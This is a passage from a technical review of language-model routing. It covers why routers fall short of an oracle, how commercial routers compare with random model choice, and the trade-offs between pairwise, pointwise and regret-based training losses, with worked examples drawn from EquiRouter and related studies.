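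Spreading queries across models in the same way helps a router only if it can tell which ones to send away from the strongest model. Suppose that on hard queries one model is right 40% of the time and ten others are each right 15% of the time. The strongest model then provides about 21% of the correct answers. A router that sent it 21% of the queries, chosen at random, and divided the rest among the others would be right about 20% of the time, compared with 40% if it always picked the strongest model.

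### Disagreements between routers

Routers with similar accuracy often choose different models. On Nine-by-30k, pairs of routers disagreed on between 3% and 53% of queries, but most of these disagreements didn't affect whether the answer was right. In a typical pair, exactly one router was right in 14.5% of disagreements, and these wins were split almost evenly. Out of 1,000 disagreements, one router would win about 78 and the other about 67.

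Small random errors could produce wins and losses that cancel out like this. They could also produce the plateau, since routers with random errors of the same size would all fall short of the oracle by a similar amount.

But if the routers' errors were independent, we would expect exactly one of two routers to be right on about 16% of all queries, based on the failure rates for hard and easy queries on Nine-by-30k. Even if a pair disagreed on 53% of queries, and exactly one router was right in the typical 14.5% of those disagreements, that would be only about 8% of all queries. The routers therefore seem to fail largely on the same queries, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could be a common preference for strong models or information missing from the query.

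### More data, larger encoders and fine-tuning

*The Routing Plateau* then tested whether better training would help. It increased the training set from 23,027 queries to 302,371, tried an encoder about three times as large, and trained the encoder together with the router (end-to-end fine-tuning). The table gives the average accuracy of eight routers.

| Change | Average accuracy | Gain in points |
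|---|---|---|
| None | 68.14% | |
| Larger encoder | 68.27% | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.56% | 0.42 |
| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33% | 1.19 |
| All three | 69.38% | 1.24 |

Every router improved, by 0.31 to 2.13 points, but on average they were still 13.27 points below the oracle. A kNN router with the extra data and the larger encoder, but no fine-tuning, also reached 69.38%.

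Random errors from having too few training examples typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so thirteen times as much data should cut them by about 70%. If these errors caused most of the gap, accuracy should have risen by far more than the half point observed.

The queries may not reveal which model will succeed, or they may contain clues that these routers can't use. *The Routing Plateau* favours the view that routers need more than the query, such as part of a model's attempted answer. But its experiment can't rule out unused clues in the query, because even its larger encoder had only about 340 million parameters. A much larger model might extract more information from the query.

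Wang and colleagues predicted how difficult a query was from the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B as it read the query. They evaluated the predictions with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which is 1 if predicted and actual difficulty always put pairs of queries in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. Within a single benchmark, the best method reached about 0.39 on categories of task that were in its training data and about 0.29 on categories that weren't. On the unfamiliar categories, ten times as much training data did not improve the ordering within a benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit is "how much a query reveals about its difficulty".

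Predicting a query's difficulty is slightly different from predicting which model will succeed, since a query can be hard for every model. But more data helped little in both studies, even though they used very different encoders. Together, these results make missing information a more convincing explanation than either study would alone.

### Commercial routers

Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs also tested 14 settings of six commercial routers on 800 queries from 17 benchmarks. They compared each setting with choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that gives the same average cost.

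All 14 settings scored lower than this random router, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference was within statistical noise only for vLLM's router, which Wang and colleagues had fitted to their own training data.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to routers that didn't yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came out less than two weeks before the test. Wang and colleagues therefore compared those routers with a random choice between two older models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. For five settings, the difference from random choice was within noise. The other nine still did worse than random choice.

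These routers did not simply default to the strongest model. Orca used 96 different models and was right on 71.0% of queries. OpenRouter's standard router, at its "xhigh" setting, was right on 78.5% at a cost of $59 per 1,000 queries. The random choice between Flash and Opus was more accurate and cheaper, at 81.2% and $10.

A router can also choose poorly because its pool contains many models that are both weaker and more expensive than an available alternative, a problem that none of the three explanations fully covers. Wang and colleagues consider a poor pool the most likely reason a router does worse than random choice. Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less, so having it in the pool mattered more than knowing when to use it.

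The routers' choices seemed to depend little on the details of each query. Harder queries were at most slightly more likely to go to stronger models, and the gamma between a query's difficulty and the chosen model's ability was never above 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all the queries from a given benchmark to one model, which suggests that they chose by the type of question and not by its difficulty.

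But ignoring difficulty can be reasonable. Suppose a model's chance of success follows a logistic curve in its ability minus the query's difficulty, and that two models have abilities of 2 and 0. At a difficulty of 1, the stronger model is 46 percentage points more likely to be right. At a difficulty of 5, both models nearly always fail, and the stronger model's advantage is only 4 points. Sending it the hardest queries would use most of the budget on the queries where it helps least.

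Knowing a query's difficulty has almost no value for choosing between two models as close in accuracy as Flash and Opus. Wang and colleagues also tested a router that was given each query's true difficulty, measured by how many of 26 models failed it. It scored within 0.2 points of random choice between the two models at all three budgets they tried. Their own router, which had to predict the difficulty, did no better.

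The benchmark grades each answer only once, and its queries may not resemble those customers send. Wang and colleagues gave the routers only the text of each query, without the tool descriptions that might accompany it in practice. The results are good evidence that these products did poorly on this benchmark, but weaker evidence about why.

### Which mistakes each explanation accounts for

Jev 1.14, the commercial decision model, made both kinds of mistake when tested on RouterBench with no budget limit. It overpaid on 79% of queries. Based on Lai and colleagues' figures, it chose a model with a worse result than the best on about 19%. It found the cheapest acceptable model on only about 2%.

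The 79% is less serious than it looks, because Lai and colleagues had instructed Jev to judge only expected quality and not to "infer or optimize resource cost". With 11 models and so many ties, a router that ignores price will usually miss the cheapest acceptable one. The 19% is a more serious failure by Jev's objective, although part of it reflects luck that no router could have predicted.

Random errors explain some of the overpayment, because they make a router choose arbitrarily among equally good models. They are also consistent with the cases where two routers disagree but their wins and losses cancel out. They can't explain why so many queries go to GPT-4. They probably don't cause most of the accuracy gap either, since more training data helps only a little.

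A constant preference explains the concentration on GPT-4 much better. The November paper makes a stronger case for this kind of mistake than the February paper does. Its evidence is weaker on how much of the preference is wrong, because answers recorded as tied can still differ in quality.

Missing information best explains why routers choose models that fail. It is harder to establish than a constant preference, because a better router might find clues that existing routers missed. But it explains why very different methods have similar accuracy and fail on the same queries, and why better training brings only small gains.

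A router that learns to pick the cheaper of two equally good models could save money on many queries, since 94.7% of those on RouterBench offer such a choice. But this would not help it pick the right model for a hard query that only one of them can answer.

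## Does training on comparisons instead of scores improve selection?

A selector only has to put the best candidate first, so it can be trained on comparisons between candidates instead of scores. Whether this improves selection depends on which comparisons the training uses and how much weight each one gets.

### What each loss counts

A *loss* is the quantity that training tries to make small. Write v for a candidate's true score, as recorded in the training data, and p for its predicted score. For one query with K candidates, the standard losses are

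squared: (1/K) Σ (pᵢ − vᵢ)²

pairwise logistic: log(1 + exp(−(p_better − p_worse))), averaged over pairs

listwise softmax: Σ tᵢ log(tᵢ/uᵢ), with tᵢ = exp(vᵢ)/Σ exp(vₖ) and uᵢ = exp(pᵢ)/Σ exp(pₖ).

The squared loss is the mean squared error. The pairwise loss compares two candidates and gets smaller as the better one's predicted score rises further above the other's. The softmax loss turns the true scores and the predicted scores into two sets of shares, each adding up to 1, and penalises the difference between them.

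Suppose two candidates are nearly tied, with true scores of 0.82 and 0.81, and another two are well separated, with true scores of 0.82 and 0.32. A predictor gets the average of each pair right but scores the worse candidate 0.10 higher than the better one. It therefore predicts 0.765 for the better candidate and 0.865 for the worse one in the near-tied pair, and 0.52 and 0.62 in the well-separated pair.

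| Loss | Margin of 0.01 | Margin of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.0030 | 0.0900 |
| Pairwise logistic | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| Listwise softmax | 0.0015 | 0.044 |

The squared and softmax losses are about 30 times larger for the well-separated pair. The pairwise loss is the same for both, although the second mistake loses 50 times as much quality. A model with limited flexibility may therefore work as hard on ordering near-ties as on the choices that matter. In this respect, the plain pairwise loss matches regret less well than the squared loss does. (Weighting each pair by the quality at stake is the obvious repair.)

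The softmax loss reflects the margin only because its targets come from the true scores. Another version gives the best candidate a target of 1 and the others 0. With two candidates, this version is the same as the pairwise logistic loss, so it does not reflect the margin either.

The problem is less serious when answers are graded right or wrong. Two models with success rates of 0.82 and 0.81 get different grades on about 30% of queries if their results are independent. The better model is ahead in only 52% of those cases, so the comparisons almost cancel out over many similar queries. With success rates of 0.82 and 0.32, the better model is ahead 91% of the time when the grades differ. The pairwise loss is therefore most likely to overweight near-ties when scores are continuous, as they are on MixInstruct.

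### Ranking scores have no fixed level

Adding the same number to every predicted score on a query changes neither the pairwise loss nor the softmax loss, so a score of 0.8 after training may not mean an 80% chance of success.

Reward models learn to score answers from people's preferences between them. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt has a guaranteed meaning.

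The pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it doesn't fix their overall level. That doesn't affect which candidate scores highest, but it means an operator can't average the scores to estimate how well a service performs. The pairwise loss can also distort the gaps between scores. If the training data always put a set of candidates in the same order and the predictor already has that order right, multiplying all its scores by ten lowers the loss further. A router that subtracts prices from its scores needs gaps on a known scale, so it can't safely use these scores.

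### Regression that concentrates on the leaders

In *Subset Ranking Using Regression*, Cossock and Zhang (2006) studied a similar problem at Yahoo, where a search engine had to put the best pages at the top. They proved that a small regression error guarantees a good ranking.

A longer version, *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, gives a general form of the bound that weights each position in the list. If only the first position counts, it reduces to regret ≤ √(2K·MSE), which gets looser as the number of candidates, K, grows.

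Cossock and Zhang therefore also prove a bound for a weighted regression that counts the squared error on the leading candidates, but counts errors on other candidates only when those candidates are overrated past a threshold.

For a single choice, suppose a poor candidate's threshold is halfway between its true score and the best candidate's. If the system selects the poor candidate, that candidate's predicted score must be at least as high as the best one's. The regret is then at most twice the sum of how far the best candidate was underrated and how far the poor one exceeded its threshold.

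For example, with true scores of 0.82 and 0.60, the threshold is 0.71. If the predictor gives both candidates 0.78, the best candidate is underrated by 0.04 and the poor one is 0.07 past its threshold. Twice the sum of these two amounts is 0.22, which equals the regret from picking the poor candidate. Underrating the poor candidate would have caused no regret. Adding more poor candidates doesn't loosen the bound, since only the one furthest past its threshold counts.

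Yahoo used a variation of this method in its search engine, but Cossock and Zhang say the details are trade secrets. A router's developer would also have to decide which candidates lead on each training query, which is hard with only one right-or-wrong grade per model.

Another of their versions lets the regression add any constant to all the predictions for a query before measuring the error, which removes the error in the query average. The remaining error is proportional to the squared error in the predicted gaps between candidates, summed over all pairs. This version is therefore both a regression and a comparison of pairs, and unlike the pairwise logistic loss, it preserves the size of each gap.

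Cossock and Zhang also warn that when grades are random, ordinary pairwise training may not find the best order even with unlimited data. Suppose one model always scores 0.60 on a type of query, while another scores 0.62 four times out of five and 0.10 the rest of the time. The second model wins 80% of comparisons, so pairwise training ranks it first. But it averages 0.516, so choosing it lowers the score by an average of 0.084 per query. Training with squared error would rank the first model higher.

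### How EquiRouter builds its comparisons

Lai and colleagues designed the router EquiRouter to avoid paying for expensive models unnecessarily. It converts the query into a list of numbers and learns another list for each model. For each model, a small network combines the two lists, and a scoring network shared by all the models turns the result into a score.

For each training query, EquiRouter forms pairs of models using a tolerance δ:

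- If one model's recorded score is higher by more than δ, it should rank above the other.
- If the scores differ by at most δ, the cheaper model should rank higher.

Suppose an expensive model and a mid-priced one both answer correctly, while the cheapest model fails. With δ = 0, the mid-priced model should rank first, the expensive one second, and the cheapest last. A ranking router trained only on differences in quality would have no training pair comparing the two correct models.

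EquiRouter applies the pairwise logistic loss to these pairs and takes a weighted average over each query's pairs. Pairs based on quality have a weight of 1, and pairs based on cost have a weight of ρ, which is 0.1 on RouterBench and 0.001 on RouterEval. The value of ρ affects the loss only on queries that have both kinds of pair, because it cancels out when every model gets the same grade and all the pairs are based on cost.

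The tolerance is zero on the three benchmarks that mostly use right-or-wrong grades, and 0.005 on MixInstruct. A positive tolerance can produce contradictory preferences. Suppose three models score 0.748, 0.744 and 0.740, and the better ones cost more. The second should rank above the first, and the third above the second, because in each case the cheaper model is nearly as good. But the first should rank above the third because the 0.008 gap between them exceeds the tolerance, so no set of scores can satisfy all three preferences.

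EquiRouter also keeps a squared-error term:

total loss = λ₁ × squared error + λ₂ × ranking loss.

The two coefficients are 10 and 1 on RouterBench, 33 and 0.15 on MMR-Bench, 1 and 50 on MixInstruct, and 10 and 10 on RouterEval. They don't directly show how much each term influences the result, because the two losses have different typical sizes, but they do show that EquiRouter trains on both comparisons and scores.

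EquiRouter predicts each model's cost, removes the models that are over the budget and picks the one with the highest score from the rest. The scores don't depend on the budget.

### Results on four benchmarks

In the November 2026 paper, Lai and colleagues report that EquiRouter had the lowest quality-neutral cost (QNC) on all four benchmarks. QNC is the relative cost of matching the strongest model.

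| Benchmark | EquiRouter | Best rival | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 0.8914 | 0.9752 (EmbedLLM) | 8.6% |
| MMR-Bench | 0.8784 | 0.9895 (kNNRouter) | 11.2% |
| MixInstruct | 0.9522 | 0.9650 (Jev 1.14) | 1.3% |
| RouterEval | 0.7778 | 0.8721 (CausalRouter) | 10.8% |

Costs on MixInstruct and RouterEval are based on model size, so those reductions are not dollar savings. The best rival comes only from the routers that reached the strongest model's accuracy, which several others narrowly missed.

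The February version, *When Routing Collapses*, gave a saving of about 17% over the strongest earlier router on RouterBench, roughly twice the November figure.

EquiRouter's peak accuracy was the highest on MixInstruct and RouterEval, and within 0.001 of the highest on the other two benchmarks. Its main advantage is lower cost. *The Routing Plateau* tested EquiRouter before the November revision and found it about as accurate as kNN, with 80.36% against 80.39% on RouterBench.

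The main experiment used 40% of each benchmark for training. With more training data, EquiRouter's lead mostly shrank or disappeared. The table compares EquiRouter's QNC with that of the best competing method in each test.

| Benchmark | 40% training | 60% training | 80% training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 8.6% lower | 3.7% higher | 0.3% lower |
| MMR-Bench | 11.2% lower | 1.7% lower | 7.7% lower |
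| MixInstruct | 1.3% lower | 4.3% higher | 1.3% higher |
| RouterEval | 10.8% lower | 2.8% higher | 1.0% higher |

LLM-Blender beat EquiRouter on MixInstruct, but it ranks answers that the models have already written, so it has information that a router doesn't. Among methods that use only the query, EquiRouter had the lowest QNC there in both tests. On RouterEval, however, it lost both times to AvengersPro, which groups similar queries and picks a model for each group.

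These tests can't establish that comparisons help mainly when training data is scarce, though that could explain the pattern. This is because Lai and colleagues kept every method's settings fixed as they changed the amount of data, and QNC is sensitive to tiny differences in accuracy.

### Which parts of EquiRouter matter

Lai and colleagues also removed parts of EquiRouter one at a time. Each cell gives the QNC, followed by the peak score.

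| Benchmark | Full EquiRouter | No cheaper-model rule | No ranking loss | No query-model interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 0.8914 / 0.8055 | 0.8932 / 0.8060 | none / 0.8049 | none / 0.8002 |
| MMR-Bench | 0.8784 / 0.7432 | 0.8879 / 0.7440 | 0.8896 / 0.7438 | 0.8879 / 0.7438 |
| MixInstruct | 0.9522 / 0.7495 | 0.9672 / 0.7500 | none / 0.7375 | 0.9715 / 0.7478 |
| RouterEval | 0.7778 / 0.7988 | 0.7878 / 0.8000 | none / 0.7733 | none / 0.7794 |

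Removing the cheaper-model rule raised QNC on every benchmark, but on RouterBench only from 0.8914 to 0.8932. When Lai and colleagues repeated the full method there with five random seeds, QNC had a standard deviation of 0.0058, about three times the effect of the rule. Each seed changed the training and test queries, so a paired comparison might detect a smaller effect, but this one result is weak evidence that the rule helps on RouterBench.

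This is surprising, because for nearly all RouterBench queries, some models do equally well at different prices. The rule's low weight on that benchmark may be part of the reason. A router also has to identify these queries without access to any answers. If it can't predict whether the cheap model will succeed, favouring the cheaper of equally good models won't help much.

The evidence is stronger on MixInstruct, where Lai and colleagues tested several tolerances with five seeds each. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.005 lowered the average QNC from 0.973 to 0.962. It also increased the saving by 1.16 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, and reduced peak quality by only 0.0003.

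A tolerance of 0.01 lowered QNC further, to 0.947. At 0.02, the router no longer matched the strongest model, and at 0.05 its peak score fell from 0.750 to 0.714. The rule saves money by accepting slightly worse answers, so a tolerance that is too large trains the router to accept meaningfully worse ones.

Removing the ranking loss hurt performance more. The peak score fell by 0.012 on MixInstruct and 0.026 on RouterEval. On RouterBench it fell by only 0.0006, just enough to leave the router without a QNC. On MMR-Bench it rose slightly.

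This is weaker evidence for training on comparisons than it looks, because the version without the ranking loss was a weak pointwise router. It scored 0.7375 on MixInstruct, while MLPRouter, a simple network that also predicts scores, reached 0.7477. On RouterEval, five of the seven existing score-predicting routers did better than it did. The ranking loss clearly helps this design, but a well-built pointwise router can perform well without it. Lai and colleagues don't report a version that drops only the squared error, so we don't know how EquiRouter would do with comparisons alone.

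The other ranking-based routers did poorly. Lai and colleagues tested LLMRank, RouteLLM and LLM-Blender on all four benchmarks, and only two of the 12 results reached the strongest model's accuracy. RouteLLM did so on MMR-Bench with a QNC of 0.9925, and LLMRank on RouterEval with no saving.

LLMRank's failures may come from its training scores rather than from ranking. Those scores already have a cost penalty subtracted, so LLMRank may give up quality to save money even when the budget is generous. A regression router trained on similarly penalised scores missed the target on all four benchmarks. EquiRouter's rule has an advantage over a general penalty because it counts cost only when quality is about equal.

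### Asking a judge to compare answers

A judge can compare answers without any new training. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers. In one condition, the judge scored each answer separately, and in the other it saw both answers and replied A, B or tie.

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
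| Recovered gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied even though the reference preferred one answer. Direct comparison picked an answer in 97.9% of these cases and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

Both recovered gains are too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. A more serious concern is that the separate scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano, as the documentation Sood found suggests, and the comparisons from GPT-5. If so, some of the improvement would be due to GPT-5 being the stronger model, and any reference labels it produced would favour its own comparisons.

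Choosing among four answers is harder, because a full set of comparisons takes six calls to the judge, while scoring each answer takes four. The results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. One solution is to count each answer's wins. Landesberg tried this on 3,741 prompts, and the recovered gain rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But only 0.02% of prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

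An appendix reports a stricter test, in which the judge made all six comparisons for each prompt.

| Method | GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | GPT-5, 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate scores | 26.2% | 79.8% |
| All six comparisons | 12.3% | 68.6% |
| Four of the six comparisons | 14.5% | 73.2% |

The figures are recovered gains. For both judges, full pairwise comparison did worse than separate scoring and used more than twice as many tokens.

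The four-comparison version seems to match separate scoring in the number of calls but not in tokens, although Landesberg describes the token counts as equal. With GPT-4.1-mini, it would use about 319,000 tokens (two-thirds of the total for the full set of comparisons), compared with 199,000 for separate scoring.

These samples are small, and Landesberg gives no intervals for them. Four comparisons also beat six with both judges, which is odd because the extra two should usually help. Chance could explain much of the difference between the methods. Even so, the test gives no reason to expect the large improvement on pairs to carry over to four answers.

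In this test, GPT-5's separate scores already recovered most of the possible gain, so comparisons had much less to add. Direct comparison is most promising when a judge gives many answers the same score but can tell them apart when it sees them together. A developer can check for this by running both methods on a sample with the number of answers the system will use.

### The case for predicting each score separately

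Hasanaliyev and colleagues built a router from simple pointwise predictors. For each of 4,000 prompts, they sampled 32 answers from each of five Llama and Gemma models, scored the answers with a reward model and averaged each model's scores. They then fitted a linear predictor for each language model to estimate its average score from the prompt alone. The router picks the language model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a penalty for cost.

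They first tested the predictors on pairs of models. For each prompt, they used the difference between the two predicted rewards to predict which model's answer would score higher. This worked about as well as a separate logistic regression trained on comparisons between those two models.

The pointwise method needs one predictor per model, while comparing every pair separately takes 10 predictors for five models and 190 for 20. EquiRouter avoids most of this growth because its pairwise loss trains one score per model. However, its training data must include results from different models on the same queries, whereas a pointwise predictor for a new model needs only that model's own results.

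Hasanaliyev and colleagues ran the full routing test with three reward models. With each one, expected-reward routing did about as well as Zooter, which learns a softmax distribution over the whole pool. They also tested a different pool of four models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions marked right or wrong, and there expected-reward routing did better than Zooter.

Expected-reward routing also did well against a rule that picked the best model for each prompt's category, such as coding or mathematics. With two of the three reward models, it offered a better trade-off between quality and cost, even without access to the categories. With the third, the category rule had slightly lower regret at one higher-cost setting.

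The evidence against pairwise training is weaker. Hasanaliyev and colleagues left a preference-based router out of the five-model test because it was more complex to train and had shown no advantage on pairs of models. Their predictors also had unusually good training data, because each score was an average over 32 answers. That makes the random error nearly six times smaller than with a single answer, which is all that many routing benchmarks record.

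Predicting average reward can also be the wrong goal. A model that usually gives poor answers but occasionally gives an excellent one may have a high average, but an operator might prefer a model that wins more often. Hasanaliyev and colleagues argue that the distinction matters little when a model's answers to the same prompt get similar rewards.

Pointwise scores are easier to reuse when prices change, because the operator can subtract the new prices from the same predictions. EquiRouter needs retraining if a change alters which of two equally good models is cheaper, but this is quick. Training it on RouterBench took about 11 seconds on a single A100 processor, with the queries already converted into numbers. Both methods also need graded answers from any new model, which are likely to take far longer to collect.

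## Does training on the cost of wrong decisions improve selection?

The plain pairwise loss penalises a flip that loses 0.01 as much as one that loses 0.50. *Decision-focused learning* avoids this by training the predictor on the regret of the choice its scores produce. An error that doesn't change the choice then adds nothing to the loss, however large the error.

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Decision-Focused Learning*, that perfect predictions would always give zero regret. The two kinds of training differ because real predictors make errors. Ordinary score fitting makes the errors small on average, while decision-focused learning is designed to put them where they cause the least regret.

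Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, illustrate this with a driver choosing between two roads. The travel time on each road follows a curve, but the predictor can only fit a straight line to each. The lines fitted by least squares stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road under a range of conditions. The lines trained on regret lead the driver to the right road in all 20 training examples, but they fit the data so poorly that they are useless for estimating travel time.

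### Why regret can't guide training directly

Developers usually train predictors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the predictor in whichever direction reduces the loss. This requires a loss that changes when the predictions change slightly, and regret usually doesn't.

Predictor A scored three candidates at 0.81, 0.82 and 0.60 when their true scores were 0.82, 0.81 and 0.60, for a regret of 0.01. Raising its score for candidate 1 from 0.81 to 0.815 brings it closer to the true score but leaves the regret at 0.01. The regret drops to zero only when that score passes 0.82. The slope is zero on both sides of this jump and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent can't use it to determine how to change the score.

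One response is to smooth the choice, so that candidates with similar scores each get a share of the selection. In *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) found that a common form of smoothing, a quadratic penalty, often leaves the gradient of the regret at zero. They simulated picking the best of 5 to 100 items whose values were whole numbers from 1 upwards, and the gradient was zero whenever the strength of the penalty was below 1.

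The threshold probably reflects the spacing of the values. The top two predictions always differed by 1, and a penalty below the threshold can't split the selection between them. A stronger penalty does produce a gradient, but only by spreading the selection over several items, whereas the system has to pick one.

### Three losses that gradient descent can use

The alternative is to minimise a *surrogate loss*, a substitute that tends to fall as regret falls but has a slope that training can follow. As before, v is a candidate's true score, p is its predicted score, and b marks the truly best candidate.

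Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed a surrogate called SPO+. For picking the highest-scoring of K candidates, it becomes

SPO+ = maxᵢ [(v_b − vᵢ) − 2(p_b − pᵢ)].

For each candidate, SPO+ takes the best candidate's true lead over that candidate and subtracts twice the predicted lead. The loss is the largest of these results. It is never below the regret, and it reaches zero once the best candidate's predicted lead over every rival is at least half the true lead. In an example from Mandi and Mahmutoğulları's paper, two items are worth 5 and 10, and training continues until the second is predicted to be at least 2.5 ahead. The required lead is much smaller for near-ties, such as 0.005 when the true lead is 0.01.

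Elmachtoub and Grigas wrote their formula for minimising costs:

maxᵢ (cᵢ − 2ĉᵢ) + 2ĉ_b − c_b,

where c is the true cost, ĉ is the predicted cost and b is the cheapest option. Replacing each cost with a negative score gives the version above. A developer who forgets to change the signs will train the predictor to find the worst candidate. Predictor A's loss would then be zero, because it correctly puts candidate 3 last.

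A second surrogate treats the choice as random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to win. Its value is the expected regret of that random choice:

softmax regret = v_b − Σ qᵢvᵢ, with qᵢ = exp(pᵢ/τ)/Σ exp(pₖ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. As τ approaches zero, the candidate with the highest prediction gets all the probability, and the loss becomes ordinary regret.

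*Cost-weighted classification* is a third approach. It learns which candidate in each pair is better, but multiplies each pair's loss by the quality at stake:

weighted pairwise loss = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)·log(1 + exp(−(pᵢ − pⱼ)/τ)),

where the sum runs over every pair in which candidate i is truly better than candidate j.

The table compares these losses for Predictors A and B and a new Predictor E, which scores the three candidates at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.75 and so picks the worst one. The temperature is 0.05.

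| | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected candidate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | 0.00007 | 0.078 | 0.021 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 |
| SPO+ | 0.03 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Softmax regret | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.147 |
| Weighted pairwise loss | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.739 |

All three surrogates rank the predictors in the same order as regret, with B best and E worst. Mean squared error ranks B last. For Predictor A, SPO+ also gives gradient descent a clear direction, raising candidate 1's score and lowering candidate 2's by the same amount.

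Softmax regret works poorly when the predictor scores the worse candidate far above the better one. Suppose one of two candidates is truly worse by 0.22, but the predictor scores it 0.50 higher. At a temperature of 0.05, the slope of the loss is about 5,500 times smaller than if the two predictions were equal, so training would barely correct the mistake. A higher temperature helps, but makes the loss a poorer match for regret.

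Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues proposed a surrogate for problems in which many choices share a constraint, such as matching workers to jobs. Without a shared constraint, the surrogate reduces to softmax regret minus a constant. Their guarantee assumes that the top-scoring option always leads by at least some fixed amount, in both the true and the predicted scores. They expect this to hold in most applications, but a router with many near-ties is an exception.

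SATzilla, a selector from the University of British Columbia, is an early example of cost-weighted classification. It picks a solver program for each problem in Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Early versions predicted every solver's runtime and picked the fastest. From about 2011, its developers instead trained a classifier for each pair of solvers to vote for the faster one, and SATzilla picked the solver with the most votes. They weighted each training problem by the difference between the two solvers' runtimes, so choosing a three-second solver over a two-second one counted much less than choosing one that took an hour.

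### How noisy grades affect these losses

The calculations above use true scores, but a router usually learns from one noisy grade per model. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible predictor, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret if a single candidate has the best average score and the scores vary continuously and symmetrically around their averages. Minimising squared error also minimises regret in this setting, but requires only the first condition. Liu and Grigas (2021) later bounded the regret that can remain when SPO+ is close to its minimum, in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*.

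Right-or-wrong grades aren't continuous, and many other scores aren't symmetric, so SPO+ can fail in the same way as ordinary pairwise training. In the earlier example, one model always scored 0.60, while the other usually scored 0.62 but averaged only 0.516. The average SPO+ loss is 0.217 if the predictor gives both models their correct averages, but it falls to 0.104, its minimum, if the predictor puts the second model ahead by 0.01. A predictor trained with SPO+ would therefore pick the worse model even with unlimited data.

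The other two surrogates, softmax regret and the weighted pairwise loss, get this example right because they account for how much each choice loses. Choosing the first model loses 0.02 on 80% of queries, an average of 0.016 over all queries, while choosing the second loses 0.50 on the other 20%, an average of 0.10.

Tied grades are another problem for SPO+. Its formula requires one candidate to count as the best even when two have the same grade, and it then penalises any predicted lead for the other. Suppose two models succeed independently on 70% and 80% of similar queries, so their grades tie 62% of the time, and the developer's rule counts the weaker model as the best in every tie. The average loss is then lowest when the two models' predicted grades are equal, although one model is 10 percentage points better. In this example, the developer can fix the problem by leaving out the ties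 or by averaging each model's grades over similar queries before training. Ties are so common on RouterBench that a developer using SPO+ there has to decide how to handle them.

### Training on regret from a router's logs

Benchmarks record every model's answer to each query, but a deployed router records only the answer from the model it chose. In *Causal LLM Routing* (2025), Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis trained routers on this more limited kind of data to maximise accuracy minus λ times cost.

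Tsiourvas and colleagues took queries from RouterBench and SPROUT, two benchmarks that record every model's result on every query. For each query, they picked one model at random, giving successful models a higher chance, and hid the other models' results.

They then estimated the missing results with a *doubly robust* method. It starts with a predicted value for every model and corrects the prediction for the model that the log shows. The correction is the actual result minus the prediction, divided by the probability that the log would contain that model. For example, suppose cost doesn't matter, a model has a predicted value of 0.70 and it had a 10% chance of selection. If it answered correctly, its estimate becomes 0.70 + 0.30/0.10 = 3.70. If it failed, the estimate becomes −6.30. Such estimates are wild for any single query but can be right on average. (Tsiourvas and colleagues limited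 the most extreme weights.)

They used the estimates to train two kinds of router. One minimised softmax regret. The other was a classifier trained to pick the model with the highest estimated value, without weighting mistakes by the value lost. The table shows results on SPROUT, which has 13 models, averaged over ten trials. Each figure is accuracy minus the cost penalty, in percentage points. At λ = 500, an extra $0.0001 per query offsets 5 points of accuracy.

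| Method | λ = 0 | λ = 200 | λ = 500 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accuracy and cost predictions, no correction | 66.88 | 61.85 | 54.08 | 38.97 |
| Separate value prediction for each model | 83.34 | 72.40 | 63.19 | 54.33 |
| kNN | 84.52 | 71.34 | 63.38 | 56.99 |
| Regression on the doubly robust estimates | 83.54 | 72.42 | 63.58 | 54.56 |
| Classification of the estimated best model | 84.20 | 73.36 | 64.03 | 54.85 |
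| Softmax regret | 84.97 | 73.89 | 65.51 | 56.95 |
| Classification with every model's result | 85.99 | 75.55 | 66.97 | 58.83 |

Softmax regret was the best of the methods trained on logs at λ = 0, 200 and 500, but kNN was ahead by 0.04 points at λ = 1,000. The last row shows results for a router that had the complete records.

The first row overstates the importance of training on regret. At λ = 0, softmax regret beat the uncorrected predictions by 18 points, but predicting each model's value separately recovered more than 16 of them. The fairest comparison is with regression on the doubly robust estimates, because both methods used those estimates and the same kind of network. Softmax regret beat this regression by 0.9 to 2.7 points across the 11 values of λ that Tsiourvas and colleagues tested.

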